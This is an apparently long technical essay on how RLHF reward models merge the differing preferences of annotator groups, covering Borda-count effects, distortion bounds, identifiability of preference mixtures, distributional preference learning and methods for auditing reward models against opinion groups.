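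A real reward model also can't set each response's score independently, because it calculates all its scores from the same parameters. A model that could judge responses only by length, for example, would learn to reward length if annotators usually preferred longer responses. It would then favour the longer of two responses even when every annotator preferred the shorter one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues discuss proofs that this kind of reversal can happen in models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, and in some more flexible ones. Large reward models are far more flexible than the length example, and the proofs don't show how often they make such mistakes. Still, a score that contradicts a group's preferences doesn't necessarily mean that another group outvoted it, since the model may have failed to learn something everyone agreed on.

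### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility can be lost by learning from comparisons alone. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a chatbot could have achieved to the average utility it does achieve. A distortion of 2 means that people could get half the average utility that was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β sets how reliably people choose the response they value more.

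If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

Suppose people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and this limit is about 2.34. If nothing restricts how far training can change the chatbot, the distortion of RLHF is higher than this limit but no higher than its square, which is about 5.5.

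In practice, developers restrict training by penalizing the chatbot for straying from the original model. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. In their construction, most people love a response C, but the original chatbot almost never produces it, so training can realistically shift the chatbot only between A and B. For example, 96% of people might value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A's average utility is then about 0.21 and B's is 0.04.

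If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the scores of A and B depend on how often each beats C. The majority almost always chooses C, so both rates are low, but the 4% minority chooses B so reliably that B wins 4.9% of the time and A only 4.6%. Training therefore shifts the chatbot towards B, which is worth about a fifth as much to people as A. This requires an extreme imbalance, with C appearing more than 100 times as often as A or B, but it shows that uneven sampling can let a small minority override a large majority, as well as the reverse. If the sampling pairs particular responses with each other, the distortion has no upper limit.

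These are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility a typical reward model loses. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the developer collects comparisons between responses the original chatbot would normally produce, which would rule out the imbalance above.

They also show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves the limit of 2.34 in the same setting. It searches for a chatbot whose responses no other permitted chatbot could beat more than half the time, without giving each response a single score. This isn't necessarily better for minorities. In the first example, the resulting chatbot would always give A, which 40% of people like least.

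A method can do well on average and still serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap, by letting the chatbot respond differently to members of different groups. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Under ordinary Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so the best fixed choice for that group would have been worth 28% more to its members. The new method cut this to 1.08. It works best when a group's members share a favourite, which clustering people by their judgements should make more likely. But the developer has to know the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to.

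### Compromise or blandness

Choosing B in the first example is easy to defend, because B is the first choice of 40% of annotators and the second choice of everyone else, whereas A is the last choice of 40%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, which is a reasonable policy for a developer who has to pick one response for everybody. Expected utility instead gives more influence to people with more extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be quite dangerous, even though it would help the students in the Pell Grant example.

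People can exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters pretended to like B least, B's average win rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would win. This seems to contradict Wojtowicz and colleagues, who prove that annotators can't manipulate pooled training in this way when they choose without error. The results differ because their chatbot picks between two responses at random, using the predicted probabilities, while the example assumes that training pushes the chatbot towards whichever response scores highest.

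The main objection is that broadly acceptable responses are often bland. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that chatbots may feel like "the safe average" partly because of this voting rule, not only because developers train them to be cautious.

Borda count doesn't always produce a bland winner, because with only two opposed groups, the larger one gets its preferred reply. In the example of the user who is struggling with a loss, if 55% of people want a religious reply, 45% want a secular one, and everyone ranks a neutral reply second, the religious reply wins with an average win rate of 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the neutral one.

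The result changes when there are more groups. Suppose a third of people want a Christian reply, a third want a Muslim one and a third want a secular one. Everyone again puts the neutral reply second and has no preference between the other two. The neutral reply is nobody's first choice, but it now beats each of the others in two-thirds of comparisons and scores about 0.69 points higher. The scores also fit the comparisons perfectly, so the pooled data look the same as data from a population that mildly prefers the neutral reply. If the chatbot initially gave all four replies equally often, training with *k* = 10 would make it give the neutral one 99.7% of the time.

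## Can the merged groups be recovered from the reward model or its training data?

An auditor cannot recover the merged groups from the reward model alone, because very different populations can produce the same scores. Whether they can do so with more access depends on what training data the developer shares. Anonymous comparisons can sometimes reveal the groups' preferences, but only under strong assumptions. Comparisons labelled by annotator are much better, because they show which opinions the same person holds.

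### Three populations with the same scores

Suppose people compare three responses, A, B and C. Here are three populations they might come from:

- Half the people rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A.
- Half the people rank them B, A, C, and the other half rank them C, A, B.
- Everyone is indifferent and chooses at random.

In all three populations, each response wins 50% of its comparisons with each of the others, so training gives A, B and C equal scores. But a developer might want to treat the populations differently. In the first, B is the natural compromise because nobody ranks it last. In the second, the natural compromise is A, and in the third, any response will do.

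Unequal scores can't prove that groups exist either, since a population that merely wavers could have produced any of them.

Training discards much of the information in pairwise win rates. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that *n* responses have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 win rates, one for each pair, but Bradley–Terry scores contain only *n* − 1 free numbers. With five responses, training reduces ten win rates to four numbers. Describing two groups would take nine numbers, four for each group's scores and one for the groups' relative size.

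Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, doesn't preserve the groups either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the resulting chatbot also follows Borda count. An auditor can still check which groups' preferences a reward model's scores fit, but has to identify the groups from other data.

### What pooled comparisons add

The training data preserve the win rates, which sometimes show that a single set of scores is inadequate. In the earlier example, where 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the win rates implied by the fitted scores were wrong for all three pairs.

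*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a more general test. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the example, B beats C 100% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. A large enough shortfall rules out every model that gives each response one score and adds the same kind of independent random error to every choice.

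Groups with different rankings are only one possible cause. Chawla and colleagues list two others: a single chooser may weigh several qualities at once, or the errors may be correlated. Passing the test doesn't rule out groups, since the three populations above all pass it.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly how much remains unknown for a single pair of responses. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, each person would have an average choice over many repetitions. The variance of those averages across people, written τ, measures lasting disagreement. It is 0 if everyone has the same average and 1 if half the people always choose A and the other half always choose B.

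If A wins 70% of anonymous comparisons, the overall average is 0.4, and τ could be anything from 0 to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If τ is 0, every judge picks A 70% of the time. If it is 0.84, 70% of the judges always pick A and the rest never do. Up to 60% of the choices could also have come from people who had no preference but had to pick something. More anonymous comparisons would estimate the 70% more precisely but wouldn't narrow any of these ranges.

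### Fitting a mixture of groups

An analyst who has comparisons between many responses can try a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several unlabelled subpopulations. If each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, the chance that response *i* beats response *j* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\sigma\!\left(r_i^{(k)} - r_j^{(k)}\right)$$

where $w_k$ is group *k*'s share of the comparisons, $r_i^{(k)}$ is the group's score for response *i*, and σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. The usual fitting method, expectation–maximization, starts with a guess at each group's scores. It estimates the probability that each comparison came from each group, recalculates the scores with those probabilities as weights, and repeats.

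The method always returns some groups, but they can be the right ones only if the mixture is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine it uniquely.

Zhao and Xia (2019) prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that this can fail. Their counterexample uses groups that disagree about one response and are indifferent among all the others. Suppose half the people choose response A over any alternative 90% of the time, and the other half choose it 30% of the time. A then wins 60% of its comparisons, and all other pairs split evenly. The results would be the same if the two halves chose A 80% and 40% of the time, or if everyone chose it 60% of the time. Adding more responses of the same kind or collecting more comparisons wouldn't help.

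Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind Community Alignment, reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*. They prove that almost every mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups is identifiable if there are at least five responses and the analyst knows the win rate for every pair.

Four responses are too few to recover a mixture of two groups because they give six win rates, but the mixture has seven unknowns. With five responses, there are ten win rates and nine unknowns. Enough equations don't guarantee a unique solution, so the researchers rewrote the equations as polynomials and had a computer solve them for one particular mixture. The only solutions were the correct one and the same one with the group labels swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this result to almost all other mixtures.

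Fang and colleagues explain that the two proofs use different standards. Strict identifiability requires a unique answer for every possible mixture, so a single counterexample refutes it. Generic identifiability allows exceptions if a mixture drawn at random has zero probability of being one. Zhao and Xia's groups form such an exception because they are exactly indifferent among all responses but one.

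Some of the exceptions matter politically, however. Suppose two groups are the same size and have opposite scores, so that each preference in one group is equally strong but reversed in the other. Every pair then splits evenly, however many responses there are. An auditor would particularly want to detect two such groups, but could not do so from these data.

Groups that are close to an exception are identifiable in theory but very hard to find in practice. If the opposed camps make up 52% and 48% of the population, all the win rates lie between 48% and 52%. Even a two-point difference from 50% reaches two standard errors only after about 2,500 comparisons of the same pair. HH and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, so an analyst can't estimate a prompt's win rates without using data from other prompts.

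Another problem is that the proof assumes exactly two groups. In *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*, Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026) try to recover groups from a table of win rates alone. In one example, the first of four responses beats each of the others 90% of the time, the second and third tie, and both beat the fourth 90% of the time.

They show that this table could come from two groups, with 90% and 10% of the population, or from three, with 50%, 40% and 10%. Both explanations include a 10% minority that ranks the responses in reverse order. But the table could also come from a population with no minority, where everyone likes the first response best and the fourth least, is indifferent between the other two, and picks the wrong response 10% of the time. Their method doesn't require each group to follow a Bradley–Terry model, which makes it more flexible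 but allows more explanations of the same data.

### Why longer rankings help

Some developers ask annotators to rank several responses, which shows more about each person than one comparison does. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D.

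Both populations divide evenly over whether A is better than B and over whether C is better than D. They differ only in which side of the first dispute goes with which side of the second. A ranking of three responses can include only one of these disputes in full, so it can't reveal how the two are connected, whereas a ranking of all four includes both.

Recovering more groups can require longer rankings. The usual model for rankings is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry by assuming a person picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Li and colleagues adapt an earlier proof that some mixtures of *k* Plackett–Luce groups cannot be told apart if people rank 2*k* − 1 or fewer responses. Guaranteeing that the groups can be recovered therefore requires rankings of at least four responses for two groups and at least ten for five.

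This is a strict standard, like Zhao and Xia's. Fang and colleagues cite a generic result that is much more generous: with complete rankings of eight responses, almost every mixture of up to six groups is identifiable. The main results therefore fit together once their assumptions are clear:

| Source | What the analyst has | Number of groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Xia | Separate pairwise comparisons | Two or more | Some mixtures are indistinguishable |
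| Zhang and colleagues (on mixtures) | Win rates for all pairs of at least five responses | Two | Almost all mixtures are identifiable |
| Li and colleagues | Complete rankings of at most 2*k* − 1 responses | *k* | Some mixtures are indistinguishable |
| Zhao and Xia | Rankings of every set of four responses | Two | All mixtures of distinct groups are identifiable |

Two simulations also seem to conflict because they used different kinds of pairwise comparisons and tried to recover different things. Li and colleagues had only one pair of responses per prompt and tried to work out which group each comparison came from. With three or four groups, fitting a mixture did no better than random guessing. Chawla and colleagues had repeated comparisons among a fixed set of items and tried to recover the groups' scores. They recovered up to four groups well and did worse with five.

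Recovering the scores doesn't solve the first problem. If one group chooses A over B 70% of the time and an equally large group does so 30% of the time, an anonymous choice of A still has a 30% chance of coming from the second group, even if the analyst knows both groups' preferences perfectly.

Asking people to rank eight or ten responses is expensive, so MoPLEx lengthens shorter rankings by having a language model write extra responses and placing them all below the ones that annotators ranked. Li and colleagues prove that this can make a mixture identifiable if their assumptions about the longer rankings hold. They checked the placement with trained ranking models, which scored over 81% of the added responses below the existing ones. But no annotator judged the added responses, so they can't provide new evidence about what any person wanted.

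### Giving each response a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method called distributional preference learning, which looks for disagreement without trying to identify groups. Instead of one score, each response gets a range of possible scores, which represents how its value might vary with hidden context. In the simpler version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, and the chance that response *a* beats response *b* is

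$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If *a*'s mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 1, *a* wins 76% of the time. If *a*'s standard deviation is 3, it wins only 62% of the time. Training can therefore detect a contested response by noticing that it wins and loses less predictably than its average would suggest.

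A second version, called categorical, divides the scale into fixed values and estimates the probability of each, so the distribution can have more than one peak.

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average variance within responses}}$$

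They attribute the remaining share, 1 − *r*², to hidden context. They tested this on the HH data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. Combining the two parts without marking which is which creates a known source of hidden context.

| Training data | *r*², mean-and-variance version | *r*², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
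| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, the combined data had the lowest *r*², as it should. But the two versions give different estimates of how much of the variation comes from hidden context, even for the same data. A value of 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from the harmlessness data alone in the other, so an auditor shouldn't treat any particular value as proof of disagreement.

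The method also seems to find disagreement where the two sets of instructions conflict. They conflict on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, because such an answer may be helpful but harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their categorical scores, which penalises contested answers, reduced this to 13%.

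An auditor could use the spreads to choose which responses to investigate. But the spreads don't show who disagrees, or whether any disagreement is lasting, because one person's inconsistent choices also widen them. The method also can't distinguish the three populations at the start of this section, because if all the means are equal, the formula predicts a 50% win rate whatever the standard deviations are.

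### Linking comparisons to a person

Annotator labels, which can be arbitrary numbers, fill in much of the missing information. In the three-response example, one repeated question and one additional question are enough to distinguish the populations:

| Population | Wins for A against B | Same answer when asked about A and B twice | Of those who prefer A to B, share who prefer B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
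| Half A, B, C and half C, B, A | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Half B, A, C and half C, A, B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Asking people the same question again separates lasting disagreement from wavering. Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ is twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. If A wins 70% of the time, two random people disagree 42% of the time. If people also contradict themselves 10% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.10) = 0.64, so most of the disagreement is lasting.

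When questions are repeated, people's memory of their earlier answers can make them seem more settled than they are. Repeating questions also can't distinguish indifference from a weak preference that produces the same mixed answers. To tell the two apart, Saravanan and colleagues recommend letting people decline to choose.

Asking the same person about different pairs shows which opinions go together. Opinion groups are defined by this information, which also made the longer rankings useful. In Li and colleagues' example, a person who compares A with B and C with D provides the missing connection without having to rank four responses at once.

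The number of judgements an auditor needs depends on what they want to learn. Estimating τ for one pair of responses with a standard error of about 0.05 takes roughly 400 people, each answering the same question twice, assuming the overall win rate is already known accurately. Even a few judgements per person can help estimate the groups' preferences if there are enough people. In their work on mixtures, Zhang and colleagues note that one common technique relies on at least three comparisons known to come from the same type of person.

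Assigning a particular person to a group takes more data from that person. Suppose two groups are the same size, and on every comparison relevant to a dispute, members of one group make a certain choice 70% of the time and members of the other make it 30% of the time. An analyst who already knows these rates and assigns each person by the majority of their choices will misplace about 16% of people after five relevant comparisons each, and about 5% after fifteen.

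Most of a person's comparisons are probably irrelevant to any given dispute. If one in five is relevant, the median PRISM annotator has about four relevant comparisons out of 19, and the error rate is 22%. The median Community Alignment annotator has about thirteen out of 67, and the error rate is 6%. Both error rates will be higher if the analyst has to discover the groups from the same data.

Since PRISM's annotators also judged different prompts, an analyst needs a model that can apply what it learns about a person on one prompt to another. *LoRe* (2025), short for low-rank reward modelling, describes each person's preferences as a weighted combination of a few shared reward functions:

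$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_b w_{u,b}\,r_b(x,y)$$

Here $r_b$ is one of the shared functions and $w_{u,b}$ is the weight that person *u* gives it. For a new person, LoRe has to estimate only a few weights from their choices, not a whole reward model. In the paper's tests, LoRe predicted preferences better than earlier methods for people in the training data and for new ones, and it kept working as the number of people grew.

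An auditor could cluster people by their weights, much as Polis clusters them by their positions on a map. But the weights form a continuum, so the earlier warnings about dividing a continuum into groups also apply here.

### Do the components match real groups?

Even if LoRe predicts accurately, we can't conclude that any one of its shared functions represents what a real group wants, because different functions can produce the same predictions. If nothing restricts the weights, an analyst can replace two functions with their sum and their difference and adjust everyone's weights to match, without changing any person's score for any response.

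Mixture components raise similar doubts. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, tested whether a mixture could separate preferences that they had deliberately combined. They used two datasets of responses judged on a total of 14 qualities, such as humour, verbosity and scientific rigour. They turned the judgements into pairwise choices, removed pairs in which every quality favoured the same response, and hid which quality each choice was based on. They then trained several reward components on each dataset, with a router that weights the components according to the prompt.

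The components that best predicted each quality averaged 92% accuracy on one dataset, RPR, and 81% on the other, HelpSteer2, compared with 66% and 76% for a single reward model. These averages make the mixture look better than it would in use, because the researchers picked the best components afterwards. When the router, trained on 50 examples per quality, set the weights from a description of what the user wanted, accuracy was 82% on RPR and 78% on HelpSteer2. This is a large improvement over the single model on RPR but a small one on HelpSteer2.

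Shen and colleagues did not use annotator identities, and they separated preferences by criterion rather than by person. A component that favours humour could represent people who like jokes, or everyone's taste on prompts that call for a joke. Either would help predict choices, but only the first would be the kind of group that matters to an audit.

The same method, MiCRo, did much worse in a test by Li and colleagues. They ranked responses by four criteria (helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following) and kept only cases where the rankings differed. MiCRo matched 27% of the rankings to the correct criterion, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, while MoPLEx matched 71%. On a second dataset with 12 demographic profiles, MiCRo scored 20% and MoPLEx 57%.

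MoPLEx's results are encouraging, but the researchers tested it on categories they had chosen in advance and gave the algorithm the number of categories. Longer rankings explain only part of its advantage over earlier mixture methods. When Li and colleagues broke the rankings into pairs, its accuracy at predicting the order of responses on the four criteria fell only from 75% to 72%, while the best earlier method reached 61%.

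Components can appear even when the choices don't come from different people. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures to the repeated choices of individual language models. When they asked OLMo 3 7B which of two American cities has the larger population, its choices required the equivalent of almost five components. These can't be groups with different values, because the question has a correct answer and all the choices came from the same model. Human choices about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice required about 2.6 components. These components might reflect different moral views, but they might also reflect considerations that the same person applies on different occasions.

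With annotator labels, an auditor can test which explanation is more likely by randomly splitting each person's comparisons into two halves and assigning the person to a group separately from each half. If the components are considerations that everyone applies at different times, the two assignments should match no more often than chance. If they are two equally large groups with the 70% and 30% preferences described above, the assignments should match about 78% of the time for someone with 67 comparisons, if one in five is relevant. A high match rate would show that people differ in lasting ways, though they might still differ only by degree.

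## How would an audit compare a reward model with opinion groups?

An auditor who can't see which annotator made which comparison can recruit new people, sort them into opinion groups by their votes, have them judge pairs of responses, and check which groups' judgements the reward model's scores match.

### From votes to pairs of responses

Suppose 1,000 people vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, such as "A chatbot should speak up when it thinks a user is making a mistake." The auditor clusters the voters by their votes, keeps those who reliably cluster together when the data is resampled, and finds two groups. Fifty members of each group come back for a second session.

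A reward model scores responses to prompts, so the auditor has to turn each statement into prompts with paired responses. For the statement about mistakes, a user might ask for a resignation letter because he plans to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. One response contains the letter and a note about the risk, and the other contains only the letter. Each statement needs several such prompts, because either response might score higher for reasons unrelated to the statement.

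The two responses in a pair should be about equally long and come from the same language model. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on PRISM, whose responses come from 21 language models. Which models wrote the two responses predicted how well the reward models did on a pair better than any other feature they examined. If one model wrote all the cautious responses and another wrote all the compliant ones, the auditor might be measuring a preference for one model's style.

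The auditor can't work out which responses a group prefers from its votes on statements, because someone may believe that chatbots should point out mistakes and still prefer a reply that simply writes the requested letter. The group's members therefore have to judge the pairs of responses themselves.

Their judgements also show whether the opinion groups matter for responses at all. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose a measure for this, which they applied to demographic groups of people rating chatbot conversations and social media posts:

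$$\text{GAI} = \frac{C_I}{C_X}$$

Here $C_I$ is how much a group's members agree with one another, and $C_X$ is how much they agree with people outside the group. If agreement, corrected for chance, is 0.40 within a group and 0.25 across the boundary, the index is 1.6. An index near 1 would mean that people who voted alike agree about responses little more than people who voted differently. The auditor should then stop, because the groups have no distinctive preferences to compare with the reward model.

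### Scoring the pairs

The auditor sets aside perhaps 100 pairs for the final test and uses the rest to remove confusing examples and find the topics on which the groups differ. If the auditor picked the most disputed pairs and then measured disagreement on those same pairs, some of the measured disagreement would be due to chance.

If each of a group's 50 members judges 30 of the 100 test pairs, 15 members judge each pair. When the whole group would split 70% to 30%, a panel of 15 has the wrong majority about 5% of the time. The group's agreement score is then

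$$A_g = \frac{\text{pairs on which the reward model and most of group } g \text{ prefer the same response}}{\text{all test pairs}}$$

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* uses a similar measure, called ranking agreement, to compare two reward functions. Its personalised reward models ordered 86–91% of pairs correctly in an experiment where the researchers knew each juror's true reward function.

The measure uses only the order of the scores because they have no common unit. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) had reward models score sentences that differed only in a pronoun. The average gap between scores for the female and male versions, calculated by occupation, was about 27 points in one model and 0.002 in another, but the first model may simply use a wider scale.

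The format of the prompt can change the order too. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez explicitly asked for a completion, 9–32% of the models' choices in the pronoun test changed. In a test of everyday moral judgements, one model's accuracy rose from 39% to almost 100% when the prompt made clear what kind of answer was expected. An auditor should therefore write prompts as real users would, try several wordings and report how often the winner changes.

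### Equal scores can hide different losses

In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Training gives B the highest score and C the lowest. If each camp is an opinion group, the audit finds:

| Pair | The 60% prefer | The 40% prefer | The reward model prefers | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | B | The 60% |
| A or C | A | C | A | The 40% |
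| B or C | B | B | B | Nobody |

The reward model agrees with each group on two pairs out of three, but strong optimisation favours the smaller group. It pushes the chatbot towards B, which is the smaller group's first choice and the larger group's second. The reward model disagrees with the smaller group only about the order of the other two responses, which matters little unless the chatbot rarely produces B. An auditor who published only the agreement scores would miss this difference and report that the reward model treats the groups equally.

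Lequeu and colleagues describe the same problem in predicting votes. One group supports a first proposal and opposes a second, and another group holds the opposite views. A model that predicts 50% support for both proposals in both groups makes the groups look identical, but a standard fairness measure finds no disparity because the model is equally wrong about everyone.

The audit must therefore report which pairs each group loses. For two groups, a short formula shows why the difference between their scores says so little. If the groups prefer opposite responses on a share *d* of the pairs, and the reward model sides with the first group on a share *q* of those, then

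$$A_1 - A_2 = d\,(2q - 1)$$

In the example, *d* is two-thirds and *q* is one half, so the difference is zero despite the disagreement. The difference can also be small when the reward model nearly always favours one side. The experts and crowdworkers whom Jha compared preferred opposite responses on 9.2% of pairs, so a reward model that always favoured the experts' choice would produce a difference of only 9.2 points.

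The share of disputed pairs on which the reward model matches each group is easier to interpret than the overall agreement scores. Suppose the groups disagree on 20 of the 100 test pairs and the reward model matches the first group on 15 of them. The agreement scores differ by only 10 points, but coin flips would produce a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, only about 4% of the time. That calculation treats the pairs as independent. If ten of the 20 came from the same statement, the evidence would be weaker, so the auditor should also count by statement.

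### Random groups and internal agreement

Even groups with no real differences will seem to disagree. If a pair splits the public evenly, two random panels of 15 people will have opposite majorities half the time. With 30 such pairs, the auditor would expect about 15 disputes by chance.

Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the group labels among the raters while keeping each rater's judgements together. An auditor could do this a thousand times and recalculate the results each time. A gap between the original groups is evidence of a real difference if it is larger than almost all of the gaps between shuffled groups. The comparison is fair only because the labels came from earlier votes on statements, not from the judgements being tested.

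An auditor who looks at five groups on ten topics makes 50 comparisons, and two or three will probably pass a 5% test by luck. Prabhakaran and colleagues report each result with and without a correction for this.

Groups also differ in how much their own members agree, which limits how well any model can match them. Suppose the reward model follows the majority of each group equally often, but one group is more united:

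| | United group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| Members who choose their group's preferred response | 90% | 65% |
| Pairs on which the reward model prefers that response | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the reward model agrees with a random member | 74% | 59% |
| Chance that two random members agree | 82% | 54.5% |

The model does worse than a typical member of the united group and better than a typical member of the divided one, even though it seems to serve the united group better by 15 points when measured against individual choices.

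Factors other than demographics can explain much of what looks like demographic bias. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared two language models' ratings of offensive text with about 220,000 human ratings from five datasets. Gender and ethnicity explained very little of the variation in agreement between models and people (a pseudo-*R*² of 0.015). Adding the difficulty of the text, how readily each person took offence and how closely that person matched their own group raised the figure to 0.213. The only difference between groups that was consistent across all five datasets was that the models' ratings were closer to those of white annotators than to those of Black annotators.

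*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison with a typical member into a formal test. The test is meant to decide whether a language model can replace a human annotator, but it would also work for a reward model if we treat the response it scores higher as its choice. It draws several people's judgements of each item, replaces one judgement with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. For example, if a group's agreement is 0.4, where 1 is perfect, its disagreement is 0.6 and may rise to 0.66, so agreement may fall to 0.34.

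About 100 items are often enough, and the test needs no annotator identities. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass with the pooled annotators but fail to match a smaller group, so they suggest running the test within each group. They also advise against using the test when agreement is below about 0.2. A group that divided would share too few preferences for anyone to represent.

Ordinary reward models often mispredict people's choices, so the baseline for comparison is low. *PEBS* (2026) trained one on the pooled PRISM comparisons of 1,113 people and tested it on 278 others. The model predicted 64% of their choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A group whose members agree with the reward model 62% of the time may therefore be no worse off than most people.

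### Reward Model Perspectives

The nearest precedent for this audit is Elle's study of seven open reward models. She used 493 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew surveys of American adults, and compared the models with 60 demographic groups in those surveys. She also compared them with 60 groups in PRISM.

The exponential formula she used turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three answers into 67%, 24% and 9%. She then measured how far percentages like these were from a group's real answers. For answers with a natural order, the distance depends on how many steps apart they are, so confusing "very good" with "somewhat good" counts as a smaller error than confusing it with "very bad". A final score of 1 means a perfect match.

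How well a model matched people depended mainly on the model. Against all PRISM respondents, the best scored 0.930 and the worst 0.732. But the models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Their rankings were most similar for groups defined by income (0.91) and political party (0.83), less similar for education (0.42), and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

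The consistent ranking may have little to do with values, because any reward model with weak preferences would most closely match the groups whose members disagree most with one another. Suppose a model gives two answers the same score, which the formula turns into 50% each. A group that splits 55% to 45% will get a match of 0.95, and a group that splits 90% to 10% will get 0.60. An auditor can check for this by including an imaginary model that gives every answer the same score. If it produces much the same ranking, the real models' preferences don't explain the ranking.

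Elle also tried to steer the models towards particular groups in three ways: describing a person, telling the model to answer as a member of the group, and including a survey question in which the person states their identity. None of these worked reliably. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without the extra text. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes similar problems in steering ordinary language models with personas.

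Mentioning a group in the prompt can also affect scores unintentionally. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) had a reward model score identical responses to prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. Scores were about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt indicated a white person or a man. The increase was 0.33 points for responses written for the "white" prompt but only 0.15 for responses written for the "Black" prompt. That difference can change which response wins, which an equal increase for every response to a prompt could not do. An auditor should compare scores only within a prompt, and leave out the user's identity unless the test is about it.

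Elle's seven models date from 2023 or earlier. Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran a more recent audit of 27 models, 16 of them dedicated reward models, but they tested for stereotypes and moral norms, not for the opinions of particular groups. One result is still directly relevant to opinion groups because it shows opposite tendencies cancelling out, as the two groups' losses do in the example with A, B and C. Skywork-8B, a widely downloaded reward model, chose the response that went against a stereotype 49% of the time overall, which looks neutral, but the figure was 36% for gender, 42% for occupation, 57% for race and 60% for religion.

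Different tests of the same bias also gave different results. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, the one with the least gender bias in the pronoun test had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes. An auditor should therefore use several kinds of prompt to test how a reward model treats a group's view of honesty.

Replacing Elle's demographic groups with opinion groups could reveal larger differences, though this is untested. Wu and Bodhwani note that groups found from behaviour may predict preferences better than demographic groups but are harder to interpret. They suggest keeping familiar labels for reporting and looking for finer divisions within each labelled group. An auditor could do this with little extra work by collecting members' ages and party affiliations and analysing the same judgements by both demographic and opinion group.

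### Similar training, different reward models

An audit of one reward model may not apply to another, even if developers trained both for the same purpose. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts as answers to a question about which is the greatest ever. The average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, which means that, leaving ties aside, two models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way on average.

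Internet users had made 1.8 million comparisons of the same items on the website EloEverything. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the website's, meaning they agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs. "Black people" ranked about 200th among the website's users but around 6,600th on average among the models. The researchers suspect that training against harmful content taught the models to avoid mentions of some groups altogether. These figures are only a rough guide to how models differ on full responses, because the website's users are not a representative sample and scoring a one-phrase answer is an unusual task for a reward model.

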